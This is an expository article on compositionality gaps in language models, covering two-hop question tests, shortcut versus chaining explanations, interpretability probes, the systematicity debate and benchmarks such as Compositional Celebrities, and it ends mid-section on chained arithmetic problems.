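# Compositionality gaps in language models and what they show about the reuse of simpler operations

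## Two-hop questions, combined skills, and two ways a model could solve them

Compositionality is a language model's ability to do a complex task by combining simpler things it can already do. Researchers test it with questions such as "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?", which requires the model to identify the author, John Boyne, and then recall his birth year, 1971. They also test it with requests that combine skills, such as "Write two sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor and a syllogism". A model can often do each part separately but fail to combine them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of twenty two-fact chains on three models with between one and two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). For each of the two facts, every model answered at least nineteen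 of the twenty separate questions correctly, but it answered only eleven or twelve of the twenty combined questions correctly. Researchers call this shortfall a compositionality gap. They measure it as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong when it gets the sub-questions right.

The compositionality gap interests researchers because it offers indirect evidence about how models work. A model that answers the combined question correctly may have chained two operations it already had, or it may have learned that particular answer as a separate fact.

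### The two-hop task

A two-hop question is a composition of functions. Let *x* be the book, *f* the function that takes a book to its author, and *g* the function that takes a person to a birth year. Then

*z* = *f*(*x*), and *y* = *g*(*z*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

The book *x* is the head entity, which the question names. Boyne, *z*, is the bridge entity, which the question describes without naming, and the year *y* is the answer entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) applies this notation to eighteen tasks, not all of which involve facts. In one, the model must add 100 to a number and double the result (922, 1022, 2044). In another, it must find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish (*bogus*, *authentic*, *auténtico*). So the simpler operations, or primitives, include procedures as well as stored facts.

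A two-hop question may or may not come with the facts needed to answer it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", whose bridge is Stevie Wonder. If the prompt first states who sang the song and who Wonder's mother is, the model only has to connect the two statements. Otherwise it must also recall both facts from its weights. Yang and colleagues note that models can connect facts given in the prompt, but they don't learn to do so automatically. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked a question that required one link and one lookup. No model trained for the study reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing,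 even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

### Composition or shortcut

Suppose a model answers 1971. It may have computed *f*(*x*), forming an internal representation of John Boyne, and then applied *g* to that representation. Or it may have learned a shortcut during training, a direct link from the book to the year that doesn't involve Boyne.

Some two-hop questions make it easy to skip the intermediate step. One of the twenty chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* is Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. Asked for the capital of the tower's country, a model could answer Paris because the tower is there, without using France. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a paper on a tool for viewing a model's internal states, uses the Sydney Opera House in a similar question because Sydney is not Australia's capital.

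Shortcuts take a lot of storage when a model needs many of them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small models on an artificial world of 2,000 entities with twenty relations each, which makes 40,000 single facts. Each fact leads to an entity with twenty more facts, so there are 800,000 two-hop chains. A model that memorised everything would have to store 840,000 items, while a model that composed would need only the single facts and some way of chaining them. But a model only has to fit the chains that occur in its training text, and a direct link for a famous book or building may take very little storage.

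The two hypotheses also don't exclude each other. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on questions that it answered correctly. In the antonym-to-Spanish task, nearly every instance showed a trace of the English antonym before the Spanish word. When the task was to go from a film to its director's birth year, almost no instance showed a trace of the director. They call these two patterns compositional and direct processing. Direct processing means only that their methods detected no intermediate result, so there may still have been one. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single prediction may combine several pathways, from matching words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning. If so, there may be no single route that a model took on a given question.

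### Skills combined at the same time

Two-hop recall is sequential because *g* takes the bridge, which is the output of *f*, as its input. The gardening request requires using two skills, metaphor and syllogism, at the same time. A passable reply would be "My compost heap is a slow stove. Every stove needs air, so the heap needs air." Neither skill requires the other's result first, but both have to shape the same words. In this reply, the metaphor is also a premise of the syllogism.

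A task that combines skills has no bridge entity for an experimenter to look for inside the model. It also has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge whether the reply shows both skills. The shortcut would be different too, because the model would be recalling, or lightly adapting, a passage from training that already combined the skills.

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), an early set of reasoning tests, already separated the two kinds of task. Its conjunction questions ask for something that meets two conditions, as in "What is usually located at hand and used for writing?" (a pen). One of its composition questions asks when Junior Cony's band first formed, so the model must identify the band before it can find the year. The pen question still has a fixed answer, which makes it easier to mark than free writing, but the order of its two conditions doesn't matter.

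### How a transformer carries an intermediate result

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel through which any component can use the output of earlier ones. Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

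We can picture the model's computation as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Information travels only up or to the right, and the model predicts the next token from the top of the last column.

This one-way flow affects how a model can answer a two-hop question. If the model first writes "The author is John Boyne", the name becomes part of its input, and the second lookup can start from the bottom layer. Writing out intermediate steps like this before the answer is called chain of thought. If the model has to answer at once, it must identify Boyne in some layer and find his birth year in the layers that remain, which is called latent reasoning. The two can overlap, since a model may have an answer before it writes the steps that supposedly lead to it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step and examined 44 multi-hop questions that it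 answered correctly. For about two fifths of them, they could read the final answer from the model's internal states before it wrote the first word of reasoning, but they did not test whether the model then used that answer.

### Reusing a fact and reusing an operation

Saying that a model "reuses" what it has learned can mean two things. It can mean that the model uses the same stored copy of a fact to answer both "When was John Boyne born?" and the question about his book. Or it can mean that the model has a general procedure for looking up birth years and can apply it to new inputs, including a person it has only just identified.

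A model can reuse the operation without reusing the same stored copy of a fact, because each pass runs through the layers once, in order. Suppose the weights in layer 10 hold Boyne's birth year, but the model does not get from the book to Boyne until layer 20. It cannot return to layer 10 in the same pass, so it needs another copy of the fact in a later layer. Wang and colleagues found this arrangement in the small models they trained. The lower layers retrieved the first fact, and the upper layers held a second copy of the facts that had served as second hops during training. The models could chain facts in combinations they had never seen, so the operation was general to that extent, but the second hop relied on the duplicate. Facts that had never served as a second hop had no duplicate, and the models failed on chains made from those facts. Two copies of all 40,000 facts would still be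 less than a tenth of the 840,000 items that full memorisation requires.

One can probe the difference by changing a stored fact and checking whether the two-hop answer changes to match. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, did this with small models and artificial facts. Some of the models ran their vectors through the same layers several times, so the same weights served both hops. These models learned to answer new combinations, but when an edit to one fact successfully changed the answer to the simple question, the two-hop answer changed to match in only 4 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the training run. In models that read from a shared memory store at several points, the figure was 71 to 96 per cent. The low figure is a little hard to interpret, because Niu could not identify a place in the models without this store where one fact could be overwritten by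 itself.

### Reading and replacing internal states

Since a correct answer is compatible with either route, researchers also look inside the model. The simplest instrument is the logit lens. At the top of the grid, the model turns a vector into a prediction by normalising it, multiplying it by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, and converting the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The logit lens does the same to a vector *h* from a lower layer:

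*p* = softmax(Norm(*h*) *W*).

The result shows which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Zahedi and colleagues used prompts of the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Gemma-3-4B-it, the lens at the prompt's last token showed the state in lower layers than the capital, as one would expect if the model were composing. But the lens may show a word that plays no part in the answer, or miss one that does. At the city's own token, the logit lens picked up the state only from about layer 22, whereas a variant that allows for what the higher layers typically do to a vector picked it up from about layer 7. Failing to find the state with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model used a shortcut.

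Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in a vector. The experimenter runs the Dallas prompt, runs it again with Oakland in place of Dallas, and records the internal states. In a third run, again with Dallas, the experimenter overwrites one vector with its counterpart from the Oakland run and lets the layers above compute as usual. If the output changes from Austin to Sacramento, the answer depended on something in that vector. In Gemma, overwriting the city token's vector changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. The reverse was true at the last token, so the relevant information moves from the city to the end of the prompt at about that depth.

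A whole vector carries the city as well as the state, however, so patching it doesn't show which of them mattered. Zahedi and colleagues therefore made a narrower edit, replacing only the component for Texas with the component for another state. This produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs when made at Gemma's city token, but in at most 8 per cent when made at the last token, where Texas is also readable. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had already got Sacramento by substituting California for Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic.

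Patching can also show whether the second hop works regardless of how the model reached the bridge entity, as it should if the model is reusing an operation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, took the internal state for a bridge entity from a single-fact question and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity from a different head entity. If the model still answers correctly, its later layers can use either version of the bridge entity's state.

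### Why reused parts would matter

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by finding circuits, small sets of components that together produce a given behaviour. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) raise the concern that if a model handles every task differently, having a circuit for each task leaves us no better off than having the whole model. If the model reuses components across tasks, one explanation could cover many tasks.

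"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model: completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives a gift, and giving the colour of one object in a list. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both. Adjusting four heads so that the model treated colours more as it treated names raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This intervention is better evidence than the head count, because it shows that researchers can use knowledge of one circuit to predict how to repair another.

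Two tasks may share components merely because every task needs them, so overlap alone can mislead. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that the same attention heads and feed-forward blocks recurred whether or not the tasks were related. With one of their two extraction methods, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that the recurring neurons typically covered only about 4 per cent of an example's circuit. Showing that a model reuses its lookup of birth years therefore requires evidence about that lookup in particular.

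How a model answers these questions also matters to anyone who wants to correct its facts. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls complex facts instead of inferring them from basic ones, editing the basic facts will never be enough, because the changes cannot spread to the complex ones.

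## What a gap between parts and whole can show about mechanism

Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, so many tests of composition rely on its answers alone. Each item in such a test yields three answers, one to each sub-question and one to the combined question. The compositionality gap is a conditional probability over these answers:

gap = P(combined answer wrong | both sub-answers right).

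This formula ignores every item on which the model gets a sub-question wrong. A second rate covers those items:

converse rate = P(combined answer right | at least one sub-answer wrong).

A model that lacks one of the two facts cannot chain them. If it still gives the right combined answer, it probably used a shortcut or guessed, which is why it matters how often this happens.

Definitions of the gap vary slightly. Khandelwal and Pavlick used some tasks that can also be done in another order (doubling and then adding 200 gives the same result as adding 100 and then doubling). For these, they required the model to get the alternative steps right as well. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, report the share of combined questions answered correctly, which they call latent composability, instead of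 the share missed. They first drop items that the model could have guessed and items where it wrote out the bridge entity. Apart from those exclusions, a latent composability of 60 per cent is a gap of 40 per cent.

The items used to measure the gap also differ between models. If a model can recall more obscure facts, its gap is measured on more obscure items, which may be harder to combine. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on items for which every model can recall both facts.

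### Two models with the same gap

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 two-hop items, and two models can each recall both facts for the same 500. Model A chains the facts by finding the bridge entity and then looking up the second fact, but this second step fails 40 per cent of the time. Model B never chains. It has memorised the combined answers to 60 per cent of all the items, independently of whether it can recall the two facts.

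| | Model A (chains) | Model B (has memorised) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined answers right, both facts known (500 items) | 300 | 300 |
| Gap | 40% | 40% |
| Combined answers right, other 500 items | almost none | 300 |
| Converse rate | close to 0% | 60% |

Both models have the same gap, although Model A reuses its facts on every question it gets right and Model B never does. We can tell them apart by comparing each model's results on the two halves of the test, because only Model A's success depends on knowing the facts.

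Real test items vary in fame, which complicates the comparison. Many texts name the author of a famous book and give the author's birth year, and some of them put the book and the year on the same page. A model that memorises text it was often trained on will therefore get more combined answers right in the half of the test where it also gets the separate facts right. If it had memorised 60 per cent of the combined answers in that half and 10 per cent in the other, it would look much like Model A without ever chaining the facts. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare items of similar fame.

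A model that chains facts can also get the right answer when one of them is wrong. One of Yang and colleagues' questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, but a model that dated her birth to 1996 would still answer correctly, because the United States hosted the Games in both years. This will happen more often on questions with few possible answers.

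### Gaps that come from noise

Suppose a model knows every fact and always answers a combined question by working through its steps in order, but each step succeeds on only 90 per cent of fresh attempts. We ask it both sub-questions once and keep the items where it answers both correctly. Then we ask the combined question, which requires the model to perform both steps again. It succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items, so the gap is 19 per cent. Combining the facts adds no difficulty here, and the gap comes entirely from errors in the individual steps. With five steps, the same error rate would produce a gap of 41 per cent.

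The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard. If the model never failed on half the items and succeeded at each step 80 per cent of the time on the other half, its average success rate per step would still be 90 per cent. But the gap would be about 14 per cent, because some of the harder items would be excluded when the model got their sub-questions wrong.

Noise of this kind can arise even when a model doesn't pick its words at random, because the model may answer correctly with one set of examples or one wording and wrongly with another. Khandelwal and Pavlick always took the most probable next token from their models, but they put ten randomly chosen worked examples before each question. Yang and colleagues chose the wording of each question at random from a handwritten set.

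Noise also makes the converse rate unreliable. The same 90 per cent model will miss at least one sub-question on 19 per cent of items, even though it has stored all the facts. It will still get 81 per cent of the combined questions for those items right, the same as on the rest. A model that chains the steps perfectly would then show no difference between the two groups of items, just like Model B. Researchers can guard against this by asking each sub-question several times in different wordings, which separates missing facts from slips. They can also compare the measured gap with 1 − *p*₁*p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates of the two steps on their own. Only the part of the gap above that figure suggests a problem with combining the steps.

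### From scores to mechanisms

A model with a large gap may still reuse simpler operations, as Model A does. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes another possibility, in which one component of a system holds representations that would support combination but a component between it and the output fails to use them. A transformer has a similar problem if it looks up birth years in layer 10 but identifies the author only in layer 20. A large gap does show that the model doesn't reliably combine the facts it knows. A gap of 100 per cent, which Khandelwal and Pavlick's smaller models came close to or reached on some tasks, would mean that the model has no working way to produce those answers under the conditions of the test.

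A gap of zero does not establish reuse either, since Model B would have no gap if it had memorised everything. Psychologists face the same problem when they test animals. In one task, an animal sees two identical red shapes and must choose between two identical blue shapes and a mismatched pair. Choosing the blue pair seems to require understanding the relation "same". But Vegner and colleagues recount experiments in which some animals solved the task by responding to entropy, roughly how varied a set of items is, without reasoning about the relation. A test is evidence for an ability only to the extent that it can't be passed without that ability. For two-hop questions, that depends largely on how the researcher chose the items. Memorisation could easily explain perfect scores on fifty famous landmarks, but it is a much less plausible explanation of perfect scores on a random sample from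 800,000 chains, because the model would have had to store nearly all of them.

Success on rare combinations is better evidence for reuse, but a new question can consist mostly of familiar material. Vegner and colleagues make this point about SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". Its designers withheld commands from training at random and tested models on them. Even when they withheld 98 per cent of the training set, each test command without an "and" had appeared in training about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this test requires only what the philosopher Robert Hadley called weak systematicity, the ability to handle familiar words in new combinations when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Strong systematicity is the ability to handle words in positions where they have never appeared.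 Small models trained by Wang and colleagues showed a roughly similar limit. They could chain facts in new combinations but failed when the second fact had never served as a second hop in training.

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly, even if the exact question never occurred in training, because the head and answer entities often occurred together there, as Scarlett Johansson and the United States do on many pages. The model may also guess a common answer from the form of the question. Yang and colleagues check for such guessing by replacing Johansson with "the person", and they discard the item if the model still gives the right answer. Once a test excludes both routes, even a modest success rate is evidence that the model sometimes chains the two facts. It doesn't follow that the model usually does, or that it uses the same stored copy of a fact for single-hop and two-hop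 questions.

Researchers often also want to know whether composition improves as models grow. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72 to 39 per cent between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, but several changes could produce such a fall. A larger model can memorise more combined answers. It may also chain the steps more often, or make fewer random errors at each step. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, the gap from noise falls from 19 to about 10 per cent. Measuring the hops separately helps to narrow down the cause. Using prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", Yang and colleagues found that larger models were clearly better at the first hop, recalling the bridge entity, but not at the second. A gap could therefore shrink because one step improved while the other stayed the same. If memorised combinations were responsible,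 we would expect the converse rate to rise with model size too.

### Observations that separate chaining from shortcuts

More informative tests vary something that should affect one route and not the other, such as how often the head and answer entities occur together in training text. If a model relies on a direct link between the entities, it should succeed more often as that frequency rises. If it chains separate facts, its success should depend on how well it knows each one, and the frequency should make little difference among items whose facts it knows equally well. Few outsiders can inspect the training text of commercial models, so researchers have to estimate these frequencies from public collections.

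Wrong answers about the sub-facts can also help show whether a model chains them. If a model consistently names the wrong author for a book and then is asked when the book's author was born, chaining should tend to produce the wrong author's birth year. A model with a direct link from the book to the year may well still give the correct one. The wrong author's birth year is quite specific to chaining, since there is little reason for the book's title alone to suggest the birth year of someone who didn't write it. A researcher who records only whether each answer is right will miss this pattern.

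Editing a single fact is a more direct test, because the edit will not change combined answers that the model stores separately. If a combined answer changes to match the edit, the edited fact probably contributed to it. If the answer does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that chains two facts may read the second from another stored copy. This result is evidence that the model does not reuse the edited copy, but it may still reuse the lookup operation.

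Researchers can also vary the type of bridge entity. In the test that Yang and colleagues designed to exclude shortcuts, the best models answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 6 per cent when it was a year. They speculate that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in the training data. Another possibility is that the upper layers hold second copies of facts about countries but not of facts about years. Either way, the result counts against a fully general procedure for chaining, which should work about equally well for any pair of facts that the model knows, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that works in some areas.

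A model may pass some of these tests on one set of questions and fail them on another. That would fit the mix of compositional and direct processing that Khandelwal and Pavlick found, which was only weakly related to accuracy.

### The older argument about systematicity

Philosophers and psychologists debated what a mind's abilities show about its structure long before large language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units, much like the artificial neural networks of the time. They defended the classical view that thinking operates on structured symbols, as if the mind had an internal language.

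Fodor and Pylyshyn start from a property they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". We would expect this if both sentences consist of the same parts in different positions. If each sentence were a single unstructured item, understanding one would no more imply understanding the other than understanding "rabbit" implies understanding "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought: people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share parts. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps one that implements a classical system.

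Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast real speakers with someone who has learned English from an enormous phrase book. That person might know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Model B is like this person. Fodor and Pylyshyn also point out that vocabulary does resemble a phrase book, since one can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Isolated facts are similar, because knowing who wrote one book doesn't mean knowing who wrote another. This is a good reason to measure the gap only on items where the model knows both facts. Otherwise the test partly measures which facts the model knows, not just whether it can combine them.

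Fodor and Pylyshyn infer structured representations from systematic behaviour, but a gap in that behaviour doesn't imply that a model lacks such representations. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an argument to this effect by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A computer could have separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears, and still run a program that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The paper applies the point to transformers, whose architecture permits systematic combination without requiring it.

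The inference from systematic behaviour to structured symbols is also disputed. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If their networks can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, but if the networks explain it by implementing an internal language, they are not an alternative to the classical view. Some connectionists have replied that a network can build one representation out of others without containing them as separate symbols. Vegner and colleagues say that a clear case of systematic behaviour without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that establishing one would require looking inside the model.

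Another assumption is that we know what the parts are. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest that a model's primitives may be whatever it has learned to represent well. If so, the step from a film to its director's birth year could be a primitive for some models, even though people describe it as two steps. The experimenter's sub-questions would then split a step that the model computes as one. We could still measure a compositionality gap, but it would compare the model's performance on three separately learned relations.

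### Competence and performance

People also fail to combine things they can handle separately. Most English speakers have trouble with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although they would easily understand that a girl hit a boy, that the boy kissed a man and that the man moved. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland saw such failures as a reason to doubt that a general procedure for nested clauses is essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the sentence overloads memory. They pointed to "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses but is easy to follow.

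Their reply relies on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to language models. On this view, a model that has the competence to combine facts might still show a compositionality gap because of a limit on its performance.

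Fodor and Pylyshyn note that people often understand difficult sentences better with more time or with pencil and paper, which help their memory without teaching them any grammar. Chain of thought seems to be an imperfect equivalent for a language model. It often helps with two-hop questions, but once the model has written "John Boyne", it faces an ordinary question about Boyne. Its success shows that it can use the second fact when the name is in the text, but not that it can do so when the name exists only as an internal state in layer 20. If the layers above hold no copy of Boyne's birth year, we could call that a limit on performance, or we could equally say that the model never learned latent two-hop recall. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw a related difficulty in the networks of their day. One can give a conventional computer more memory without changing its program, but adding units to a network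 changes the connections that do the computing.

The distinction is most useful when it leads to an experiment. Firestone gives two cases with opposite results. Infants drop toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float, the infants stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might be due to the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, so in his case removing the obstacle did not reveal a hidden ability.

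Researchers can investigate a compositionality gap in the same way, by removing a suspected obstacle and measuring again. Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts normally gave worked examples without stating the task, so a model might have failed because it hadn't inferred what the task was. When they added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. The instruction may have clarified the task, or it may have steered the model towards chaining by naming the two steps. In either case, part of that model's original gap came from how the researchers had posed the task.

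## Compositional Celebrities and later tests of sub-questions against their combination

The term "compositionality gap" comes from a 2022 paper by Ofir Press, Muru Zhang and colleagues, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They wanted questions that combined two facts that had probably each appeared many times in a model's training data, but not together. They chose celebrities because many pages state when and where a famous person was born, but few connect the birth with a golf tournament or a telephone code. Press and colleagues paired such facts to make about 8,600 two-hop questions in 17 categories, and called the dataset Compositional Celebrities.

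One of the questions is who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Its two sub-questions are what year Bieber was born (1994) and who won the Masters in 1994 (José María Olazábal). If a model answers both correctly but names another golfer when given the combined question, the item counts towards the gap.

Press and colleagues tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including both the original versions and versions trained to follow instructions. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Larger models answered many more of the sub-questions correctly, but their accuracy on the combined questions rose more slowly, and the gap stayed at roughly 40 per cent. Press and colleagues concluded that larger models had learned more facts without improving as much at combining them. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that in some model families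 the gap shrank with size but did not close.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. One of the largest GPT-3 models answered 45 per cent of the combined questions correctly overall. It answered 85 per cent correctly when the question asked for the internet domain of a celebrity's birthplace. When the question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the celebrity's birth year, it answered only about 1 per cent correctly, although it got 80 per cent of the sub-questions in that category right. The bridge entity is a country in the easy category and a year in the hard one, the same contrast that Yang and colleagues found in their shortcut-free test. The easy category also leaves more room for shortcuts. GPT-3 gave the correct domain for Plato's birthplace, but texts about Plato mention Greece so often that a model could reach ".gr" without looking up where he was born. A singer's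 name gives no similar clue to the Nobel laureate of the singer's birth year.

Press and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in the sub-answers predicted whether it would answer the combined question correctly. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every token in an answer and rises as it becomes less sure. For each combined question, they used the perplexity of whichever correct sub-answer the model was less sure of. The model answered 43 per cent of the combined questions correctly when this perplexity was between about 1.2 and 6.7, and 81 per cent when it was at most 1.002.

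The lower figure could be mostly noise. For a single-token answer, a perplexity between 1.2 and 6.7 corresponds to a probability between about 81 and 15 per cent, so we would expect a model to get many of these facts wrong when it has to recall them again. The upper figure is harder to explain as noise. A model that gives both facts with near certainty should almost never get either wrong, yet the model still failed on about a fifth of the combinations.

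*Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that the gap mixes facts a model recalls unreliably with facts it recalls reliably but can't combine. Its protocol therefore counts an item only if the model answers consistently across several wordings. This rule would probably shrink the gap on Compositional Celebrities, but the failures among the most confident answers suggest that some of the gap would remain.

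### Self-ask prompting

In the second half of their paper, Press and colleagues found that chain of thought narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it, and they introduced a more structured variant called self-ask. The prompt begins with worked examples. Each example starts with the question of whether follow-ups are needed, then gives a follow-up question and an intermediate answer, and continues this way until the final answer. A model given the Bieber question after these examples writes a follow-up about his birth year, answers 1994, then writes and answers a second follow-up about the 1994 Masters.

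To test the method on more varied questions, Press and colleagues wrote 125 two-hop questions by hand, choosing ones that Google's search engine answered wrongly. GPT-3 got 17.6 per cent right when it answered directly, 46.4 per cent with chain of thought and 57.6 per cent with self-ask. They suggest that self-ask does better because it separates dividing the question from answering the parts. The format also lets a search engine answer the follow-up questions in the model's place, but this raised the score only to 60 per cent, or three more questions. Missing facts therefore can't explain many of GPT-3's remaining errors, unless the search engine lacked those facts too.

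### Two documents in two languages

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, extended the comparison between sub-questions and their combination to questions whose facts are given to the model in two documents. One example question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to find the actress's name, Shirley Temple, in the first document and her position, Chief of Protocol of the United States, in the second. The first document might be in English and the second in French.

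Meng and colleagues took English questions from two existing datasets and discarded every question that the models could answer with a necessary document missing. This left 803 two-hop questions and 509 longer ones. They then had GPT-4o mini translate everything into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Their main model was Gemma-3-27B, and they scored answers by F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

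The language of the second document mattered much more than that of the first. Putting the first document in a different language from the question lowered the average score of four models by 0.8 points, while putting the second in a different language lowered it by 8.5. The second document also contains the answer, which the model has to translate, so the larger drop may not mean that the second hop is harder. Part of the drop for Russian, Arabic and Chinese questions came from models answering in the wrong language.

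Meng and colleagues also asked Gemma the two sub-questions separately. They report a compositional failure rate of up to 18 per cent, meaning the share of wrongly answered combined questions for which both sub-answers were right. The compositionality gap usually means the reverse, the share of questions with both sub-answers right for which the combined answer was wrong. The 18 per cent comes from questions and documents all in Chinese. When the languages were mixed, the highest rate was 11 per cent.

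One can convert the rate into a gap only by knowing how many combined questions the model got right. In the all-Chinese condition, both sub-answers were right for about 80 per cent of the correct combined answers. If Gemma answered a share *a* of the combined questions correctly, then

gap = 0.18(1 − *a*) / (0.18(1 − *a*) + 0.80*a*).

This is about 18 per cent if *a* is a half and 31 per cent if *a* is a third. A model can therefore have a low compositional failure rate and still have a sizeable gap, because if it gets many sub-questions wrong, many of its failures come from those errors instead.

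The opposite pattern was more common. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, Gemma got only the first sub-question wrong for 33 per cent of its correct combined answers. The figure was 25 per cent for Arabic questions and 12 per cent for English ones, and 7 per cent when the question and all the documents were in English. The share with only the second sub-question wrong never exceeded 5 per cent.

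These answers, like those counted in the converse rate, may come from shortcuts that skip the bridge entity. In the *Kiss and Tell* example, a model might ignore the actress and pick the only government position that stands out in the second document. Meng and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer this way in English, but only before translation, so they measured how much each document contributed to the answer. They deleted the document's tokens and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total contribution, and its share was usually larger when the first sub-answer was wrong than when it was right. Adding documents on topics similar to the first document's also lowered scores on these questions more than adding unrelated documents did.

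So the model was using the first document, which is evidence against the simplest shortcut. It may have formed a usable internal representation of Shirley Temple but been unable to write her name as the scoring required. Writing the name would be harder in Chinese or Arabic because it has to change script. The model may instead have matched a name that occurs in both documents without working out what role she played in the film. We can't tell which happened from the answers alone, and the model would have completed both hops only in the first case.

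Asking Gemma to think step by step helped only a little with the compositional failures. Meng and colleagues then supplied the sub-questions. The model answered the first, and they inserted its answer into the second. After it answered that one, they showed it both questions and answers and repeated the original question. On the items where Gemma had failed despite two correct sub-answers, the average F1 score rose from 7 to 40. Even 40 is surprisingly low, because the second sub-question has the same answer as the original question, so the model only had to repeat what it had already written. Some of the remaining errors may have more to do with the wording or language of the answers than with combining facts.

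### Chained arithmetic problems

The same comparison works for problems that a model solves in writing. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) paired 1,200 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, so that the answer to the first in each pair became a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of the Scottish ones are female. That makes nine Scottish unicorns, six of them female, so *X* = 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker has a volume of *X* cubic inches and is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

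The prompt told the models to solve the problems in order and to explain each step. Hosseini and colleagues compared accuracy on the pairs with the product of the accuracies on the two sets of separate problems:

Δ = *S*_comp − *S*₁ × *S*₂.

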